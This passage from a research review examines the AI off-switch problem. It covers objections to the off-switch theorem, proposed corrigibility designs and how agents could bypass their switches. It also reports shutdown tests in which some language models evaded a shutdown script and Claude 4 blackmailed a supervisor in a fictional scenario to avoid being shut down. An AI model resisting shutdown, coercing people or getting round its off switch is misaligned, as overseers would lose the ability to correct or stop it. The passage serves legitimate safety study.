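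Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the magazines are clutter and thinks its owner answers wrongly 20% of the time. Throwing them out at once is worth −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2 by this rule. If the robot asked and she said no, it would be only 69% sure that they were clutter. Throwing them out would then be worth −10 + 0.69² × 20, or about −0.4, so it would leave them. The robot can foresee that if it asked, it would do as she said, with a 98% chance of avoiding harm and a 72% chance of getting the full 10. Asking is therefore worth −10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.72² × 10, or about 4.8, so the robot throws the magazines out before she can answer. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would lose nothing by hearing her answer, because it would throw them out even if she said no.

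This sort of caution is less worrying when the owner's answer is binding. A robot following the squaring rule would defer to an owner who errs up to about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for an expected-utility maximiser. In the off-switch game, the rule never leads a robot to act at once if it would otherwise have deferred, because deferring mostly replaces harmful outcomes with harmless ones, but it can lead the robot to switch itself off instead of asking.

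The second kind of agent has imprecise beliefs, so it works with a range of probabilities. On one common rule, it judges each plan by its lowest expected utility over that range. Suppose the robot knows only that the owner's error rate is between 5% and 50%. If she said no, it would stop, because she might be right 95% of the time. If she said yes, it would go ahead. The robot would therefore follow her answer if it asked, and the expected utility of asking could be as low as 4, if her error rate is 50%. Acting at once has an expected utility of 8 whatever her error rate, so the robot doesn't ask.

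The third kind of agent doubts that it will draw the right conclusion from what it hears. Suppose the owner never makes mistakes, but the robot thinks there is a probability k that it will misinterpret her answer. Asking and then deciding for itself is worth 9 − 10k, so it doesn't ask if k is above 10%. Neth thinks advanced agents will probably have such doubts, because exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation in large problems and a sophisticated agent would know that its own machinery can go wrong.

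But part of the theorem still holds despite Neth's first objection. If the owner never makes mistakes and pressing the switch directly cuts the power, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, however much she values the magazines. All three agents would accept that, including the third, because it has nothing to misinterpret. Their reluctance matters if her answers might be wrong or if the robot decides for itself how to act on them.

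### Doubting the human's answer

Neth's second objection applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Such an agent may still doubt that a person's answer shows what she really wants. Rob followed this decision rule in the hotel example, and he stopped asking Alice once he thought the chance that her answer was misleading was above about 1.2%.

Some of this doubt comes from faulty equipment, such as a microphone that makes "yes" sound like "no", which designers may be able to fix. But people also lie about what they want, deceive themselves and give misleading answers for strategic reasons. Designers could try to make the agent assume that nobody does this, but Neth argues that an agent with such a poor understanding of people would do badly at many useful tasks. His example is the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another.

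One referee of the paper suggested that an agent in this position should not defer. Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally by his own lights and that his refusal looks acceptable from outside if his prior is reasonable, but the same reasoning can look very bad if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences exactly, and Neth thinks specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. He borrows an example from Russell in which a robot's plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange. If the robot is confident in the plan and somewhat unsure what people's objections mean, it may go ahead without asking.

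Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove that AI agents will defer faces a dilemma. Strong guarantees require strong assumptions that real agents may not satisfy, while weaker assumptions cover more agents but prove little. He allows that some intermediate assumptions might work, and that an agent might defer nearly all the time. That is enough for ordinary errands but may not be enough if one refusal could do irreversible harm.

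### The toddler and the adult

An agent is sometimes right not to defer. The self-driving car with a toddler on board should keep going when the child presses a big red button. The car may also be right to ignore some adults, and the assistant with the old code was right to run it without asking. But a car that mistakes its passenger for a toddler will ignore the button for the same reason.

Suppose the car is 99% sure that driving on is worth 10, with a 1% chance of an undetected danger that would make it worth −100. On average, driving on is worth 8.9. A toddler presses the button half the time, whether or not there is any danger, so a press gives the car no information. Obeying the button would be worth only 4.45 on average, so the car correctly drives on.

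Now suppose the passenger is an adult who gives the right signal 99% of the time, but the car has mistaken her for a toddler. Obeying her button is worth about 9.8, so the car should defer to her. She smells burning and presses the button. Given how reliable she is, the chance of danger is now 50%, and driving on is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, but the car still values it at 8.9.

In both cases, the car is right about what people value, and its initial beliefs about the danger are correct. It is wrong only about who is pressing the button. It can't discover this error by checking its arithmetic, because the arithmetic is correct. The passenger can't correct the error by pressing again, because the car expects toddlers to do that too.

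A parent can see that the passenger is a toddler and lock the button before the journey starts, so the car never has to judge whether its passenger is worth listening to. Deciding whether to lock the button is harder with adults, who are sometimes wrong about what is good for them and sometimes the only ones who have noticed a danger such as smoke.

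## Designs in which shutdown does not depend on the learned values

Carey would rather not rely on the learned values for shutdown. He proposes a small piece of code that watches for shutdown commands and can stop the agent by itself. Programmers might be able to verify code that small, meaning that they could prove it does what it should. Carey sets three requirements for an agent that contains such a module:

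- The module can override the agent's actions.
- The agent has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
- The agent has some small incentive to keep the module.

These should hold even if the designers have made large mistakes in the agent's reward function, its prior or its list of possible actions.

Building a module that can override the agent takes ordinary engineering. Removing the agent's incentive to get around the module is harder, because a proof about the module doesn't cover the rest of the agent. In the attic robot example, the fixed shutdown rule worked as designed, but the robot avoided it by taking the ladder.

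The small incentive to keep the module matters because a trivial advantage can change the choice of an exactly indifferent agent. When the robot gained 0.01 by taking the ladder, a bonus of 0.02 for passing the button would have kept it on the stairs. If it had gained 5, the bonus would have had to exceed 5. Designers have to choose the bonus before they know how much the robot will gain from the ladder under a faulty reward function.

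Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe an agent like this within an assistance game, but he doesn't describe one. Later proposals differ mainly in how they would remove the agent's incentive to bypass its off switch.

### Obedient agents and vigilant people

Carey returned to the subject with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023), which asks what people need in addition to a working switch. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their three conditions for the off-switch game:

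- Obedience: if the human says stop, the agent is certain to end up shut down.
- Vigilance: the human says stop whenever carrying on would be worse on average than stopping, given what she has seen and been told.
- Caution: shutting down at the outset does no harm on average.

Carey and Everitt call the combination shutdown instructability and prove that it leaves the human no worse off on average. In the one-round game, the human either stops the agent or lets it do something worth at least as much to her as stopping it, whatever she has seen. Her average result is therefore at least as good as an immediate shutdown, and caution guarantees that an immediate shutdown is worth zero or more.

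None of the three conditions refers to the agent's values, so a robot with a sign error in its learned values could meet them all. But obedience alone is not enough to prevent harm. A robot that always stops on command may still do a lot of damage if it shuts the attic door so that its owner can't see what it is throwing out. A car that stops dead in the fast lane when someone switches it off is obedient but not cautious.

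Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent. A perfectly corrigible assistant does harm if its owner approves harmful plans, and an assistant that ignores its off switch may happen to do good.

Staying vigilant is hard for the human. Suppose a robot's plans gain its owner 2 units of value in 95% of cases and lose her 50 in the other 5%. If she never stops a good plan, she has to stop at least 24% of the bad ones to break even. If a bad plan loses her 500, she has to stop at least 92% of them. The robot can make bad plans easier to catch by keeping her informed, or harder to catch by filtering what she sees.

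Nayebi objects that this approach assumes an explicit baseline for human utility, which limits its practical use. The conditions also describe a safe arrangement but not how to train an agent that satisfies them.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi's own proposal divides the agent's reward into five parts and ranks them lexicographically, so a lower-ranked part affects the agent's choice only when all the higher-ranked parts are tied. From most to least important, the parts reward waiting for permission, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The proposal enforces this ranking with weights. The weights below are invented, but they satisfy Nayebi's conditions for a robot whose task is worth between −54 and 54, as it is under the attic robot's faulty formula.

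| Part of the reward | Best score | Worst score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for permission | 1 | −1 | 500 |
| Keeping the switch usable | 0 | −1 | 400 |
| Telling the truth | 1 | −1 | 300 |
| Avoiding side effects | 0 | −1 | 200 |
| Doing the task | 54 | −54 | 1 |

A robot that acts without waiting loses 2 × 500 = 1,000 points. The most it could gain is 908: 600 for truthfulness, 200 for side effects and 108 for the task. It can't gain anything for the switch, because a robot that waits already has the best score there. Acting would therefore leave it at least 92 points worse off, so it always waits. It also has no reason to press its own button, since switching itself off scores −1 for deference.

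The sign error no longer affects shutdown. The faulty robot still expects up to 54 from clearing the attic, but that is far less than it would lose by not asking. Nayebi's single-round theorem requires only that the task reward stay within its limits, so the reward can be wrong in any way within those limits. The theorem also holds however unreliable the human is and whatever the human and the robot each know.

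In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, always waiting lowered the average payoff. Nayebi's assistant can avoid that loss by truthfully telling its owner which kind of code it has.

Frequent questions are a more serious drawback. The kitchen robot with 100 small steps would have produced a total of 89 for its owner without asking. Under Nayebi's ranking it asks at every step, and each answer subtracts 0.2, so the total falls to 79 even if she never makes a mistake. A self-driving car with this ranking would also obey the toddler.

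If the agent has to learn its reward, a second theorem limits how often it will act without permission, lie or cause side effects:

Pr(failure) ≤ (ε<sub>plan</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Here ε<sub>plan</sub> is how far the agent's plans fall short of the best ones, and ε<sub>model</sub> is the largest error in its learned reward. The three Δs are safety margins, such as the 92 points above. With the weights in the table, the lowest failure rate that can be guaranteed is about 10% for a robot that plans perfectly and never misjudges its total reward by more than 1.

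Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem makes the much stronger assumption that the error is bounded in every situation. A robot with a low average error could judge deference correctly in a million ordinary situations and still count taking the ladder as waiting. A larger weight on deference wouldn't help, because it would multiply the mistake too.

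The theorem for many rounds is even more restrictive. Let γ be the value of a reward one round from now, as a fraction of its value today. As the 2025 paper states the theorem, every safety margin must be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its limit. The smallest margin can't exceed the weight on side effects, and Nayebi's other conditions make the sum more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1. An agent that plans a hundred rounds ahead needs a γ of around 0.99. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because the agent might disobey once to collect points in many later rounds.

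Nayebi also considers an agent that a hacker has altered. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. This result doesn't rule out Carey's module, since programmers can often prove things about one small program that they can't prove about all programs. In a workshop version from February 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for agents that change their own values or get people to change them.

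### An agent that can refuse but has a reason not to

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts from an arbitrary goal and changes how the agent earns reward for pursuing it. The method can be applied to the coffee robot, which disabled its switch because a 10% chance of shutdown was worse than a 2% chance of spilling the coffee.

1. Make the agent short-sighted. It receives its whole reward for an action immediately, and the reward is the long-run value that it predicts for the action under its original goal. It therefore has no stake in what happens to it later. But these predictions still favour disabling the switch, because a robot without a switch delivers more coffee.
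2. Let the agent refuse any shutdown command at no cost. Disabling the switch is now a waste, because the robot can ignore the switch for free.
3. Reward each action as if the agent were going to refuse, whether or not it does, and add a small bonus if it accepts.

With a bonus of 0.01, the robot's options are worth the following:

| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
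| Leave the switch alone, refuse commands | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept commands | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Disable the switch, refuse commands | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Disable the switch, accept commands | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The robot now does best to leave the switch alone and accept commands. The bonus can be any size above zero, since it only has to break a tie. Hudson assumes that the agent's goal doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions, and proves that the method then works for every goal that doesn't value avoiding updates for its own sake, with no loss of performance until a command arrives. The predictions don't have to be accurate, because the robot uses the same prediction for accepting a command as for refusing it, so an error affects both equally.

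The method also avoids a problem with utility indifference, which could lead an agent to build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button whenever a coin comes up tails. Hudson's agent values the coin toss as if the agent were going to refuse the shutdown command, so it would gain nothing from the arm and wouldn't spend resources to build it.

If taking the ladder gains the robot 0.01, the robot still takes it, just as it did under the simple version of indifference. Hudson notes in a footnote that the method doesn't discourage an agent from preventing an update when it loses nothing by doing so, so designers have to make the agent lose something if it disrupts the command channel. The robot even counts as corrigible by Hudson's definition, although its owner can't stop it from clearing the attic. The definition requires only that the agent's best actions be the same as if no update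 could ever change its goal, and the robot would have taken the ladder in that case too.

Designers must also give the agent a reliable way to refuse shutdown and then rely on the agent not to use it. If training left the agent with its original goal instead of the transformed one, this mechanism would make shutdown easier to resist.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. In one, an agent heading for a target had to cross squares that might shut it down. Some squares sent legitimate commands and others sent illegitimate ones, and the agent could disable either kind. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the illegitimate kind, as Hudson intended. Ordinary agents, agents with an extra reward for being updated and agents with a fixed rule to accept legitimate commands almost never did. The failure of the fixed rule fits Carey's argument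 that an agent bound to obey a command has a reason to avoid receiving it.

In the other gridworld, an agent earned reward for picking ripe or unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal again came closest to the behaviour Hudson wanted. A large reward for being updated also did well, but it often made the agent ignore nearby ripe fruit and go looking for a supervisor.

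The method can extend to agents that the first agent builds, if the first agent can also refuse updates on their behalf. Hudson admits that this version is more stylised, because someone would have to define when one agent has created another. Accepting an update also can't undo harm that happened before anyone sent it.

### No preference about when to stop

An agent resists shutdown because it prefers a longer run to a shorter one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents not to have such preferences. Thornley's agent may prefer one trajectory (a complete course of events from the agent's start to its shutdown) to another only if both have the same length.

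An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two identical £10 notes would choose whichever one came with an extra penny, but a penny wouldn't decide the matter for someone who can't say whether they would rather be a doctor or a musician. Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, an agent with this kind of gap in its preferences maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

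Suppose a robot sorts parcels, and its owner may switch it off at noon or let it run until evening. The robot could spend part of the morning blocking the switch, which would reduce the chance of a noon shutdown from 50% to 10%.

| | Parcels if it stops at noon | Parcels if it runs until evening | Expected parcels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Blocks the switch | 8 | 18 | 17 |

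An ordinary robot compares 15 without blocking the switch to 17 with blocking, so it blocks the switch. Thornley's robot makes a separate comparison for each length, 10 without blocking to 8 with blocking, and 20 to 18. Blocking is worse at both lengths, so the robot leaves the switch alone. This result holds even if the robot's values are badly wrong, as long as blocking the switch uses up something it wants. If the robot could use parts of the switch to sort parcels faster, blocking would be better at both lengths, and the robot would block the switch.

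*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) trains such agents by reducing the reward each time an agent chooses a run length it has chosen before. Suppose, for illustration, that a run normally earns 1 but earns half that if its length is a repeat. Over two runs, an agent that always chooses the long one gets 1.5, while an agent that chooses between long and short at random gets 1.75 on average. If the agent can't remember its earlier run, random choice is the best it can do.

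Their agents learned to choose randomly between lengths and to collect rewards effectively at each length, but the gridworlds were very simple. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to neural networks. According to the forum summary of the same title, the team trained gridworld agents and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On tasks they hadn't seen in training, these systems also chose randomly between lengths and collected rewards effectively at each length.

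A random choice of length is only indirect evidence of shutdownability. An agent that chooses at random will delay its shutdown about half the time when delay is free, so the important question is whether it would pay for the delay. Cullen and colleagues tested this by letting the language models pay to influence when shutdown occurred, a situation unlike their training. Before training, Qwen paid with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with one of 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. These are substantial improvements, but a model that still pays nearly a third of the time is not reliably shutdownable.

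Thorstad objects that Thornley's agent performs worse because it ignores the length of a run. He compares it to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. This reasoning overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent likewise tries to do best in a run of each length but overlooks that it could have a longer run.

In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. If an agent can reach one coin in a short run and two in a long one, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects two, while an agent that picks a length at random collects 1.5 on average. If the long run offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Yet both agents get the maximum usefulness score in Cullen and colleagues' tests, which compare an agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a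 run of that length. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Part of this loss is intentional, because designers don't want an agent to delay its shutdown to get more coins. But the agent also gives up harmless benefits. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the parcel robot has no reason to spend ten minutes charging, since charging reduces the number of parcels it sorts in a run of any given length. Thorstad thinks people may accept such losses if the danger is real, and that they should first find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown when it matters.

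Hudson objects that unlikely events can dominate the agent's choices. Suppose the parcel robot will almost certainly run for one day, with a one-in-a-million chance of running for a year, but gives both lengths equal weight. It can spend half of today preparing for a long run. Preparing reduces today's total from 10 parcels to 5 and raises the total for a year from 3,000 to 3,500. The average of the two totals rises from 1,505 to 1,752.5, so the robot prepares, and almost certainly wastes half the day. Hudson adds that the same effect can make an agent incorrigible.

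### Giving the shutdown command absolute priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) allows for gaps in the human's preferences, whereas Thornley leaves gaps in the agent's. In the paper's version of the assistance game, a person may find two options incomparable. For instance, a customer-service worker choosing between saving the company money and following its returns policy may think neither is better overall.

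Most systems that learn from human choices require people to pick one option. The worker might then choose the refund on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday, and a robot that assumes she has a single ranking will treat the difference as an error. A robot defers less to people it considers unreliable, including when they try to switch it off. If the robot can learn two utility functions, one for money and one for policy, it can recognise her changing answers as a sign that the options are incomparable. In one simulation, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two such functions from 100 choices among 60 options.

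This removes one source of error in the human model, but it doesn't make the robot obey a shutdown command. To do that, Benavoli and colleagues add the command to the options the robot chooses between. Like a fixed reward, a fixed value for shutting down would lead the robot to either evade or seek shutdown, so the value has to depend on the command. A person prefers the robot to be off when she says "shut down" and to keep working otherwise.

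A finite penalty for evading the command could still be too small. If evasion loses the robot 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 makes evasion worthwhile. Ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough small gains add up to more than any large loss. Benavoli and colleagues drop this property by having their robot rank its options by obedience to the command and consider the task only to break ties. Nayebi gets a similar ranking from finite weights by limiting how much the task can be worth.

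Benavoli and colleagues admit that a robot would have difficulty learning this priority from preference data. If designers build the priority in, errors in the robot's learned task values don't affect it, but the robot still has to recognise the shutdown command. Carey's robot that recorded both "shut down" and "pause for a minute" as "stop" could rank obedience above everything else and still respond to "shut down" by pausing for a minute and then carrying on.

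Absolute priorities also cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot could spend all day checking its microphone, which would cut the chance of missing a shutdown command from two in a billion to one in a billion. If it ranks its options by the probability of obeying, it checks the microphone every day and never sorts a parcel. Designers could tell it to ignore differences that small, but they would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience the task is worth.

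| Proposal | What must be correct | What may be wrong | Cost | Strongest evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carey's verified module | The module, and the agent's incentive to leave it alone | The prior, the reward function and the list of actions | Unknown, since Carey gives no full design | In his games, a fixed shutdown rule makes a losing game winnable if the agent can't get round it |
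| Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability | The agent's obedience, the human's judgement and the safety of shutting down | The agent's values | Constant human attention | Proof that the human is no worse off on average |
| Nayebi's ranking | The four safety scores in every situation, and the limit on the task reward | The task reward, within its limit | A request for permission before every action | Proof for a single round |
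| Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation | A free way to refuse, a command channel that is costly to disrupt, and training that instils the new goal | The original goal and the agent's predictions | A working means of refusing shutdown | Proof, and two gridworld experiments |
| Thornley's agents with no preference about length | The lack of preference, including in new situations, and a cost to resisting | Preferences between runs of the same length | The benefits of running longer | Gridworlds, and two language models that became about half as likely to pay to influence shutdown |
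| Benavoli and colleagues' absolute priority | Recognition of the command, and its priority over the task | The learned task values | Possibly the whole task, for a tiny gain in obedience | Proofs, and simulations of preference learning |

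## What tests of existing systems show

The theory assumes that someone can build an agent whose goal is to maximise a human utility it doesn't know. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Scott Alexander reports MIRI's view that nobody knows how to do this with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. A deep-learning system starts by behaving at random, and training gradually shifts it towards whatever scored well. This works for goals like winning at Go or predicting the next word of a text, but there is no obvious place in the process to specify "maximise what this person wants, and stay unsure what that is". Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of any concept. He writes that nobody knows how to make an AI that has the goal of producing staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise, and that then looks at snow, sees that it is white and chooses to make paperclips.

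Inverse reinforcement learning has worked in real machines. In Alexander's example, an AI learned to fly a helicopter from recordings of a skilled pilot. But researchers had written the model of helicopter flight and left only a few numbers for the AI to fill in.

Russell replies that the objection applies only to AI based on deep learning, and that some AI isn't. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, combines a neural network with old-fashioned search through possible moves, and future systems may also include parts that people can program directly. Yudkowsky accepts this but sees two remaining problems. A system that pursues a simple goal in training may stop when it becomes much more capable and starts, for example, building other AIs. Designers also can't yet specify goals about the outside world, such as making paperclips, let alone satisfying a person's wishes. They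 can train a system to make a webcam image look full of paperclips, but not to make real paperclips beyond the camera's view.

### An assistant that builds houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, takes up his example and extends AlphaZero to assistance games. In the game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns them both 1 point, and each wrong one loses them 1. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

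The assistant's neural network predicts what the person will do next and how likely each type of block is to belong at each position in the finished house. AlphaZero doesn't need either prediction. The assistant plans by simulating many ways the game might continue, and it scores each move by its average reward over these probabilities. Suppose it is 40% sure that a stone block belongs in a certain spot. Placing one has an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it does better to work elsewhere until it has seen more of what the person builds. If it were 80% sure, the average reward would be 0.6.

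So designers can build uncertainty about a person's goal into a system that uses deep learning. But AssistanceZero doesn't solve Yudkowsky's second problem. The training software had access to the correct house in every game, so it could calculate the reward exactly and correct the network's predictions, whereas nobody has a correct specification of human values to use in this way.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard deep-learning method with no separate step for predicting the goal. The first version built none of the house, and the best built about 7%, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped PPO slightly. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

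Training also required a model of the person. The team recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight human models. Two assumed that people choose nearly the best moves. They predicted people's actions poorly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The model the team chose combined imitation of the recordings with some planning, and finished 26%.

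The team then trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. This tested assistants whose human model was wrong, but the team measured only how much of the house got built and how much work that took. The assistants trained with the two near-optimal models did worst, which fits Skalse and Abate's warning about learners that assume people choose perfectly.

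Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One predicted the person's next move, like an autocomplete tool for programmers. The other started as a copy of the first and learned to imitate an expert human helper. A simulated person needed 245 building actions when working alone, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. The team didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a system on people's ratings of its outputs, because it was hard to apply to this game. The comparison therefore leaves out an important part of how companies train chatbots.

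Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, once alone and once each with the imitator, AssistanceZero and a human expert, in varying order. They rated the imitator's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The off-switch theorem also relies on the assistant inferring what a person wants from what they do. But this assistant can put the blocks back if it thinks the person made a mistake, and the game has no off switch. The houses in the tests also came from the same collection as those in training, so the assistant's prior was roughly right. A harder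 test would pair an assistant trained only on houses with someone who wants a bridge, and give that person an off switch that the assistant could wall in with blocks.

### Assistance games played by language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models through assistance games, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task got done. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, avoid the training problem by taking a finished language model and adding the assistance game around it. Their system, REVOIR, handles an ambiguous request in three steps:

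1. The language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts answers and clarifying questions, simulates the user's replies, and estimates how good the result would be under each interpretation.
3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and replying, and asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting.

For example, suppose the system is 60% sure what the user means, the right answer is worth 1, and each exchange with the user reduces that value by 0.2. If its answer is final, answering now is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.8, so it asks. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, so it answers without asking.

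In the experiments, REVOIR did adapt in this way. When simulated users could correct its answers, it needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models rarely asked for clarification and generally asked less when set to reason for longer.

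An agent can sensibly act first and accept corrections later when answering a trivia question, but not when deleting a file. REVOIR would reflect this difference only if someone set a high enough penalty for a wrong action.

A narrow prior may be less of a problem for REVOIR than for the household robot that could describe magazines only by their age and condition. REVOIR's theories are sentences in ordinary language, and the language model can propose new ones after each message, so an objection could lead it to propose a theory it had missed. REVOIR could still reject the correct theory or never propose it.

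Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a user model that differed from the simulated user it faced, and they describe the system as reasonably robust to such errors. They measured the quality of its work and the number of questions and corrections, but not whether it would resist being stopped. In the version with corrections, the user could end the conversation after any answer, and the assistant could not prevent this.

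REVOIR looks only one step ahead because finding the exact best strategy would take too much computation. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that some loss from limited computation is unavoidable. They study a human and an assistant who repeatedly play the same kind of game, where the assistant observes only the human's actions. Their algorithms run efficiently and, over enough rounds, guarantee an average of about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned. They prove that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. The off-switch theorem assumes an agent that always finds its best move, so an agent that only approximates its best move could fail to defer even if its beliefs were correct.

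### A prior that a person can't correct

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines a robot that starts with a false belief. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each will add one more, the person first. The person wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

A standard IRL robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. On that assumption, someone who wants A would always start at the side, while someone who wants B would start there half the time, so a block at the side doubles the odds of A. If the robot was 75% sure of B, the probability of A rises from 25% to 40%. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes B. Whenever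 the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, a person who wants A cannot get it, wherever they start.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes people choose their moves to inform it. The robot expects someone who wants B to start on top, since a block at the side might suggest A. If the person places a block at the side, the robot infers that they want A and completes it, even if it was almost certain beforehand that they wanted B.

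This solution replaces one model of human behaviour with another, which can also be wrong. Suppose 75% of people really want B and build without thinking about what the robot will infer. Half of those who want B start at the side and get A, so the new robot builds the wrong shape 37.5% of the time. The standard robot always builds B, so it is wrong 25% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This responsiveness is worth some extra mistakes if the prior may be badly wrong. But by "corrigible" they mean that a person can steer the robot towards a different goal, and their example has no off switch.

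### Language models that avoid shutdown

Shutdown tests on language models measure more directly whether a system will let itself be stopped. In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

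The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

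Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising, because the models had been given a task and nothing indicated that shutting down would do anything except interrupt it. A Google DeepMind team tested this explanation in its own version of the experiment, with a stricter standard that counted a model as complying only if it ran the command immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time without advance instruction, and 84% of the time when the team had warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. Its recorded reasoning often included speculation about whether getting past the shutdown was part of the test.

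The team then spelled out that shutdown mattered more than the maths, and that the way to shut down was to keep running the command. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and also complied when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run. All three models complied even without the clearer instructions when the shutdown came only after they had submitted their answers.

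These results are evidence against the idea that the model avoided shutdown in this experiment because of an urge to survive. But a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is behaving much like Russell's coffee robot, which has no such urge either. Encouragingly, an instruction can change the model's priorities, whereas the coffee robot has only one goal.

The DeepMind team didn't test Grok 4, the model that had been hardest to stop. Schlatter and colleagues' clarified instructions worked less well than the DeepMind team's, even in the DeepMind version of the experiment, so the wording also mattered. 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. All of these models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

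Thorstad doubts that Schlatter and colleagues' results support fears of an existential catastrophe. They studied one task, in which carrying on would do no significant harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He thinks the results for the other twelve might even be evidence against widespread resistance. But the three models that resisted most were also the most capable, so good behaviour by weaker models is only limited reassurance about stronger ones. He advises making shutdown requests clear and giving reasons for them, which is easier in a planned test than in an emergency.

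The results of an Anthropic experiment are harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Thorstad recounts that the company's Claude 4 model inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would share their goals. Most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from self-preservation, poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

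None of these tests directly confirms or refutes the off-switch theorem. Companies train language models partly on human preferences, but don't design them to maximise a human utility that the models are uncertain about. A model that stops when the instructions are clear may have inferred what the user wants most, as an agent in an assistance game would, or it may just be following orders. A test could distinguish these by giving the model good evidence that someone triggered the shutdown by accident. An obedient model would still stop, while an agent that defers only because a shutdown is evidence of what the user wants might carry on.
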